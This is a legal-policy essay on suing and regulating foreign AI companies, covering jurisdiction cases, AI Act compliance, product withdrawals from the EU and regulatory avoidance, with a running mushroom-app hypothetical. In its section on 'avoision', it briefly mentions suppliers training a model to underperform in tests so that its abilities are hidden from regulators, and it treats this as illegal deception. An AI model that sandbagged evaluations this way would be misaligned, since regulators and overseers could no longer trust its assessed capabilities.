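The customer could also sue the supplier in its home state. The supplier would probably ask the court to dismiss the case because it belongs in Germany. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed such a dismissal in a case about a plane crash in Scotland, although the claimants had sued the American manufacturers at home. The defendant has to show that the foreign court is a realistic alternative. When Brazilian health insurers sued the medical device company Stryker in Michigan, an appeals court reversed the dismissal because Stryker had not provided evidence of this, as Orrick's *Personal Jurisdiction/Forum Non Conveniens* (2018) explains.

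Losing this argument might not hurt the customer much, because American judges usually dismiss such a case only if the defendant agrees to let the foreign court hear it. She could then sue in Germany, and the defendant's agreement would make the judgment easier to enforce in the United States.

### An American user and a foreign maker

Suppose a woman in Oregon uses the same app, eats the same kind of mushroom and sues the Singapore maker in Oregon. The court must have personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. A company can face any claim in its home state or country. To be sued in another state, it must have deliberately done business there, and the claim must arise from or relate to that business.

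In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey lost four fingers in a metal-cutting machine made in England. The manufacturer had sold its machines through an American distributor, and no more than four had reached New Jersey. The US Supreme Court held that the worker could not sue the manufacturer in New Jersey. Four of the six judges in the majority thought that the manufacturer had aimed at the United States as a whole but not at New Jersey. The other two ruled more narrowly that so few sales were not enough to allow the suit. They worried that a potter in Appalachia might otherwise have to defend a lawsuit in Hawaii because a distributor sold one of his mugs there.

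*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) was more helpful to injured people. A woman died in Montana when her Ford Explorer crashed. Ford had built and first sold that car in other states, but it advertised, sold and repaired the same model throughout Montana. The Supreme Court held that her family's representative could sue Ford in Montana.

*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) applied these ideas to software. A man in California bought clothes on his phone from a shop that used Shopify, a Canadian company, to process payments. He said Shopify had put tracking software on his phone and built a profile of him. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in California. It held that a company can aim its conduct at a state even if it treats people in every other state the same way.

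That matters for apps, because app stores let makers choose countries but not individual American states. The maker in Singapore chose the United States, not Oregon specifically, which would count in its favour under the four judges' reasoning in *Nicastro*. But unlike the potter, who didn't know where his mug would go, the maker knows it has customers in Oregon because the mushroom app records where people take their photos.

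*Briskin* binds federal courts in Oregon and eight other western states, but it concerned deliberate tracking, not a defective product. In 2023 the same appeals court refused to let a man in Hawaii sue the Korean manufacturer LG Chem there after one of its batteries exploded in his mouth. LG Chem had other business in Hawaii, but it had not sold that type of battery to consumers there for their own use. A foreign model supplier could make a similar argument if another company built its model into a product the supplier never intended. Courts have not yet applied these cases to an injury caused by a foreign AI app.

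### Disney v MiniMax

The most relevant ruling on a foreign AI company came in May 2026. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. had sued the companies behind Hailuo, an AI video generator, for copying their characters. The defendants were SXJT, a Shanghai company that does business as MiniMax, and Nanonoble, in Singapore. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026*, MiniMax argued that it was only a brand name, not a legal entity.

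Judge Stanley Blumenfeld in California allowed the case to go ahead. *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (Loeb & Loeb, 2026) explains that he relied on an application to register the name MiniMax as an American trademark. He considered the companies' contacts with the United States as a whole because no single state's courts could hear every kind of claim against either company. Loeb & Loeb say he found jurisdiction over both defendants, but *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) mentions only SXJT. The finding is preliminary, so the companies can still contest the facts.

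A small foreign software company is much easier to sue when a court considers its business across the whole country. The court took the same approach in *Plixer v. Scrutinizer* (2018), in which a firm in Maine sued a German company over a trademark. The German company had no American office, but it had earned nearly $200,000 from 156 American customers over three and a half years. An appeals court held that this was enough for it to be sued in the United States. LexBlog describes the test the court applied.

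However, the federal rule behind both decisions applies only to claims under federal law, such as copyright and trademark claims. Claims for injuries from defective products normally arise under state law. Disney can therefore rely on MiniMax's contacts with all 50 states, while the woman in Oregon must show contacts with Oregon. Congress could change this by passing the AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025. The bill would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems and require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive court papers.

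A claimant also needs evidence that the right company did business in the state. After a serious car accident in New Mexico, a woman sued Mazda's Japanese parent company there and lost because she presented almost no such evidence, according to Orrick's *Personal Jurisdiction/Forum Non Conveniens* (2019). In *Wang v. PDD Holdings, Inc*, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the copyright claims against the foreign parent of the shopping app Temu. But *Shirokov v. Ardatovskiy* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, shows that regular sales can be enough, even through a website open to everyone.

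If the woman in Oregon wins, she can try to seize the maker's income from the American app stores. She would face the same problem in Singapore as the German customer, but she would do better against a maker in Munich. A German court would check whether the American court would have had jurisdiction under German rules, and an injury in Oregon meets that test. It would not enforce punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and can far exceed the victim's loss.

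### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in an English court over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI is based in London, so jurisdiction was not a problem. Getty had to drop its claim about the model's training, which had probably taken place abroad, but the court still considered its argument that importing the trained model was unlawful.

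In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument because the model's weights did not contain copies of Getty's photos. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that she did accept that downloading the weights in Britain counted as importation. People who used the online version received no weights, because the model stayed on servers abroad. Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that if importation were the only test, a supplier could avoid liability by keeping its model on a foreign server.

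Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because some images contained its watermark. The judge held Stability, not the users who wrote the prompts, responsible for those images because Stability controlled the training data, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*.

The judge allowed an appeal on whether something can be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy. Tobitt (2025) reports that she thought the question could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, but the appeal cannot revive the training claim.

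The trademark ruling is more encouraging for an injured person than the copyright one. The court held a supplier responsible for what its model produced for people in Britain, even though the training had probably taken place in the United States. But trademark law protects brands, and a court might not apply the same reasoning to a poisoning. The distinction between downloads and online access should matter less in an injury claim under the new EU directive, which covers software provided either way.

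### Group actions

Many people with the same complaint can share the cost of experts and lawyers. A 2020 EU directive lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of consumers, including over defective products and breaches of the AI Act. Germany's 2023 version requires an organisation to show that the case could affect at least 50 consumers. To win money for them, the organisation must also show that their claims are essentially alike.

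That is better suited to 10,000 people who paid for an app that never worked than to 50 people with different injuries. An organisation could instead ask the court to decide one question the injured people share, such as whether the app was defective. Each person would still have to prove their own injury and loss.

The consumer rule doesn't let people combine their claims in one person's home court. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems could sue Facebook in Vienna over his own data, but could not use the rule for claims that other users had transferred to him. Group actions can use other rules, and in December 2025 the court ruled that foundations representing Dutch App Store customers could sue Apple in Amsterdam.

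A group action helps most against a rich model supplier, because the claimants can jointly pay for the tests needed to prove that the model was at fault. Against a four-person company in Singapore, it would help establish liability, but the claimants would have to share whatever money the company had, and the judgment would be no easier to enforce there.

### Insurance

Insurance could change the result more. If the maker has liability cover for claims in Germany, it has less reason to ignore the case, because its insurer will normally hire lawyers and pay any settlement. But the policy may exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The injured person also usually can't sue the insurer directly under a voluntary policy. Tran warns that relying on private insurance could deepen inequality, because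 people in countries with weak insurance markets would find it harder to get compensation.

The customer's own insurance may be more dependable. About nine in ten people in Germany have statutory health insurance, which would pay for her treatment no matter who was to blame. Her insurer could then claim that money from whoever is liable. It has lawyers and may see several similar poisonings, so it is better placed than she is to pursue a company in Singapore. She would still have to sue for her lost income and pain and suffering. An uninsured woman in Oregon would have to claim her hospital bills as well.

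### The mushroom app

The customer's chances of suing and collecting differ a good deal among the three companies. "Untested" marks steps that courts have not yet ruled on in a case about an injury caused by an AI product.

| Step | Maker in Singapore | US model supplier | German retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| German court hears the claim | Likely; untested | Likely, but it may object that it delivered only to Singapore; untested | Yes |
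| German law applies | Likely; untested | Likely, unless it could not foresee a German launch; untested | Yes |
| She obtains the evidence she needs | Not needed for a default judgment; otherwise difficult | Possible through an American court; untested | Mostly her own account and other people on the walk |
| She collects the money | Possibly from app-store income in Ireland; in Singapore only if the maker took part or agreed; untested | Likely, if she wins | Yes |

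If the retailer's guide told people to trust the app, she should sue the retailer first. That would be a local case about a careless guide, and she wouldn't need to know how the model works. If the guide was careful, that leaves the maker, which is probably liable but hard to collect from, and the supplier, which can pay but may not be at fault. She can sue both in the same German court, and the supplier might offer a settlement to avoid a public trial about its model.

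In the open-weight variant, the American company has no record of her photo to disclose. It can also argue more convincingly that it could not have foreseen an app in Germany, unless it offered the download there itself. In the own-brand variant, the customer avoids all the cross-border steps, because the retailer is liable as the manufacturer even if its guide did nothing wrong.

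## Do companies comply, leave or restructure?

A German retailer that sells the app under its own brand can't avoid German law, but a foreign company can follow the rules of the user's country, stay out of that country, or arrange its business so that fewer rules apply. That choice largely determines whether an injured user can find anyone to hold accountable. Some companies do more than one. Meta has published documents that the AI Act requires for some of its models, but refuses to license others to businesses in the EU.

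### Who complies with the AI Act

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that model suppliers can sign to help show that they meet their duties under the Act. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. By September 2026, the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers were not on the list. About 190 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. That code also covers deployers, and labelling content costs much less than documenting how a company trained a model.

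Whether a company has signed the code is a poor guide to what it does. The Act requires suppliers to publish a summary of each model's training data. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which had all signed the code, had released new models without a meaningful summary. Meta never signed, but it has since published summaries for three models.

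Early in 2026, only four suppliers had published a summary, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) listed MiniMax as the only Chinese supplier with a summary. By 2 December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, including some from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, and 46 models without one. The number of summaries had doubled, but about a third of the models that needed one still seemed to lack it, much as in August.

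These counts are estimates. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* points out that there is no official register of summaries and that nobody audits them. Many summaries also reveal little. By December the lab had graded 64 for usefulness and given only 11 a B or better, mostly those from small companies and open-source projects. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta got above a C. In August the lab found that no supplier had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them.

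Nobody seems to have published a count of the foreign suppliers that have appointed an EU representative. Suppliers' summaries of training content can show some appointments, because the template has fields for the representative's name and contact details. MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) names Prighter GmbH but gives no address. MiniMax also ticked a box saying it had signed the code of practice, although it was not on the Commission's September list of signatories. DeepSeek did not appoint a representative under the GDPR until late May 2025, months after Italy's order against it, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026).

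Besides avoiding fines, model suppliers have a commercial reason to comply, because a maker that needs documents for its own compliance may prefer suppliers that provide them. In its *Terms & Policy*, MiniMax presents the summary as a service to customers who want to use its models in the EU.

A representative gives an injured person somebody in the EU to write to and perhaps sue, whereas a training summary is of little use to them. The evidence therefore somewhat supports applying the law of the user's country and holding model suppliers accountable, at least when the suppliers are large. There is much less evidence about small app makers, whose compliance nobody tracks in this way.

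### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when companies find it easier to follow them everywhere than to run a separate European version of their product. Examples from AI are mixed.

In April 2023, while ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. A setting like this takes little effort to offer worldwide, but when Meta prepared to train AI on public posts in 2024, it gave Europeans a form for objecting and gave Americans no equivalent. Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Facebook had moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from a contract with its Irish company to one with its American parent, which made it harder for them to rely on European law.

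The effect is likely to be stronger for training, where separate versions cost far more. Anyone can read a training summary once it is online. European rules may therefore give a person in Nairobi a better product and more information, but if the product injures her, she generally can't use the EU's liability rules to claim against the supplier's representative in Vienna.

### Products that arrived late or not at all

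Companies have held several AI products back from the EU, usually for less than a year.

| Product | Company's stated reason | Arrival in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's chatbot | Talks with privacy regulators | July 2023, almost four months after its first release |
| Meta AI, an assistant | The Irish data protection authority's request to delay training on Europeans' posts | March 2025 |
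| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Duties under the Digital Markets Act to open its systems to rivals, which Apple said could weaken security | Spring 2025, about five months after the United States |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | No specific reason | February 2025, less than three months after the United States |
| Meta's image-reading Llama models | "The unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" | Llama 4's licence still excluded EU businesses in April 2025 |

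The regulator's role is best documented for Bard and Meta AI, because the Irish authority had publicly raised concerns about both. Apple and Meta were campaigning against EU rules when they gave their reasons, so their statements were also lobbying. For Sora, regulation is only a plausible guess, since companies also stagger launches when they are short of computing power.

The AI Act's duties for models began only in August 2025, so none of these cases is evidence that those duties kept a product out of the EU. Axios reported in 2024 that Meta's concern with its Llama models was the GDPR. Yet Meta planned to release them in Britain, which had almost the same data protection law. This suggests Meta worried less about the law's wording than about how EU regulators would apply it.

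Licences can keep a model out of Europe for longer. Llama 4's terms keep its image-reading models from EU developers, but the restriction "does not apply to end users" of products containing them. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video model released in December 2024, is stricter. It "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea" and also forbids using the model's output there. Tencent gave no reason in the licence. Regulation is a likely reason, though Britain had no general AI law.

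Under its licence, Meta would struggle to argue that it had clearly excluded the EU and passed its duties as a model provider to a foreign maker. Tencent has a much better argument under its own licence. But Tencent has not excluded Europe altogether, since it has published a training summary for a newer model, Hy3.

### What happened to apps after the GDPR

Well-known products get press coverage when they stay out of a market. To find out what small makers do, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play from July 2016 to October 2019, checking each quarter which were still available.

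In the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect, 600,000 apps disappeared, compared with about 100,000 a quarter before the run-up to the law. The number of available apps fell by about a third in a year, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. Of the apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to location or contacts, 29.7% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps.

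Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The fall in new apps may have mattered more, because the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Using a model of what people choose to install, the researchers estimated that the GDPR would reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third in the long run. The estimate excludes any value of privacy that people don't consider when they choose an app.

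The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of apps unaffected by the GDPR. Apps from India, Japan and four other countries outside the EU disappeared about as often as European ones, so either the GDPR changed the market worldwide or something else was removing apps everywhere. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, in a critique for the University of Oxford (2022), attribute the losses to Google's removal of old and low-quality apps at the time. They point out that Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the GDPR took effect, a similar share to before.

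That makes it hard to believe that the GDPR caused most of the disappearances. The fall in new apps is more convincing evidence, because Janßen and colleagues found that new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no effect. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey is more direct evidence, but it covers only German developers who were still in business.

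AI apps may react less to the AI Act than other apps did to the GDPR. The GDPR threatened the income of apps that relied on targeted advertising, whereas the AI Act imposes few requirements on most consumer apps. But small makers have the least money for legal advice and the least to lose by leaving a country. Withdrawal shows that the law of the user's country can affect companies abroad, though, like removal from an app store, it can leave people already injured with fewer assets to claim against.

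### Avoiding the Act without leaving

A company may prefer to keep its European customers while escaping some of its duties under the AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines "avoision", conduct that follows the Act's wording but defeats its purpose and saves the company money. It cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. It groups avoision methods by the part of the Act a company exploits.

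| Part of the Act | Example | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Its scope | A recruiter abroad reads an AI system's ranking and sends only a "human" decision to an EU employer | If the recruiter merely approves the ranking, a court could find that the output is used in the EU |
| Its exemptions | A company calls product development "research", or releases a model as open source without the parts others need to use it | The exemptions have conditions, and a paid product is hard to pass off as research |
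| Its categories of AI, risk and company | A supplier markets a tool for schools as a general-purpose model, which avoids the duties for high-risk systems | Advertising aimed at schools is evidence of the intended purpose |

The last group also includes keeping the computing used to train a model just under the threshold for systemic risk, and describing a product's intended purpose so narrowly that customers who go beyond it take on the provider's duties. Customers can try to avoid those duties too, by steering a high-risk system with written prompts instead of retraining it and then arguing that they have not modified it enough to become its provider.

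Yew and colleagues present these as predictions, and when they wrote, no court had interpreted the Act and there was little evidence of companies responding to it in any of these ways. Some of the methods look weak. They suggest that a deployer might move its servers out of the EU, but the Act applies to a deployer in the EU wherever its servers are. They also include training a model to underperform in tests, which they compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. That seems to fall outside their own definition, because a supplier that hides its model's abilities from the Commission is illegally giving it misleading information.

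The difference between planning and evasion is whether a company's conduct matches its paperwork. A supplier that doesn't want the risk of operating in Europe may lawfully refuse European customers. But the refusal is a pretence if its contracts exclude the EU while its sales staff seek clients in Munich.

Some conduct in between is lawful on paper but artificial, and EU courts can sometimes deny a company the benefit of it. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company had collected export subsidies for potato starch that it sent to Switzerland and brought straight back. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company can lose a benefit if it meets the formal conditions only through an artificial arrangement designed to obtain that benefit. A court might apply the same principle to a recruiter who approves every AI ranking without reading it, although no court has yet done so under the AI Act.

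These methods mostly hurt users by making it unclear which company had which duty. They weaken the case for relying on detailed duties for makers and suppliers. They affect strict liability for defective products less, because it doesn't depend on whether an AI system is high-risk or how much computing power went into it.

### Chinese products from Singapore companies

Several AI products developed by Chinese companies reach foreign users through a company in Singapore, as Talkie does.

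A start-up with its team in China built Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding. In 2025 the company moved its headquarters and some of its engineers to Singapore and cut most of its remaining staff in China. Meta agreed to buy the company that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would review the sale, so the move had not freed the company from Chinese oversight.

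ByteDance offers a chatbot called Cici outside China. Cici's terms name a Singapore company, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., and Forbes reported in January 2024 that the app ran on OpenAI's models. A user misled by Cici at that time would have had a contract with a Singapore company that belonged to a Chinese group and used an American supplier's model.

Chinese companies can lawfully operate through a Singapore company, but this doesn't exempt them from the AI Act. They more likely do it to attract foreign investment, reassure customers who distrust Chinese companies, and get access to American models, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer in China. In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing to serve any company more than half owned by companies from China or other unsupported countries, wherever it operates. A supplier can therefore restrict customers by ownership as well as location, although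 Anthropic did so for national security reasons, not to help injured users.

The effect on a user depends on what the company in Singapore owns. She may find Singapore's courts easier to use than Shanghai's, especially if she speaks English, and she may be able to collect there if the company holds the product's income. But if the money and the engineers are in China, she could win against a company that can't pay her and has no access to the evidence.

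The practice also weakens the case for relying on a company's home state to regulate it. It is unclear which state that is, and Singapore may see little reason to police a product developed and used in other countries. App stores become more useful because they can remove the app no matter which company it is listed under.

### The mushroom app

If the US supplier's licence bars customers from using its model in any product for the EU, the maker in Singapore has to decide what to do about its users in Germany.

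If the app's maker obeys the licence, it can remove the app from the German app stores. It also needs to block photos taken in Germany, because people there may still have the app on their phones. If it does both before January 2027, this app can't injure the customer, and the retailer needs another app or a guide who knows mushrooms.

The maker could instead switch to a supplier that allows use in the EU. That would be ordinary lawful planning, and the customer might gain a supplier with an EU representative. But the new model could make different mistakes, so the maker would have to fine-tune it and test the app again. A small company in a hurry to keep its German customers might skip the tests.

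The customer is worst off if the maker ignores the licence and says nothing. The maker takes over the model provider's duties, but a company willing to ignore its licence may well ignore them too. The supplier can say that it neither wanted nor foresaw a German launch. The customer's lawyer should ask what the supplier knew, because the photos reaching its servers may have carried German locations. If the supplier noticed them and kept taking the maker's money instead of cutting off its access, the exclusion in the licence looks much less sincere.

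In the open-weight variant, the supplier cannot cut off users' access to the model. The exclusion is very easy to write and may still protect the supplier from claims, so the supplier has good reason to include it even though it does little to protect users.

The licence matters least to the customer in the own-brand variant, because the retailer is liable to her even if nobody had permission to use the model in Germany. The retailer could try to recover its loss from the maker for supplying an app it had no right to sell there, but the customer's claim would not depend on whether the retailer succeeded.
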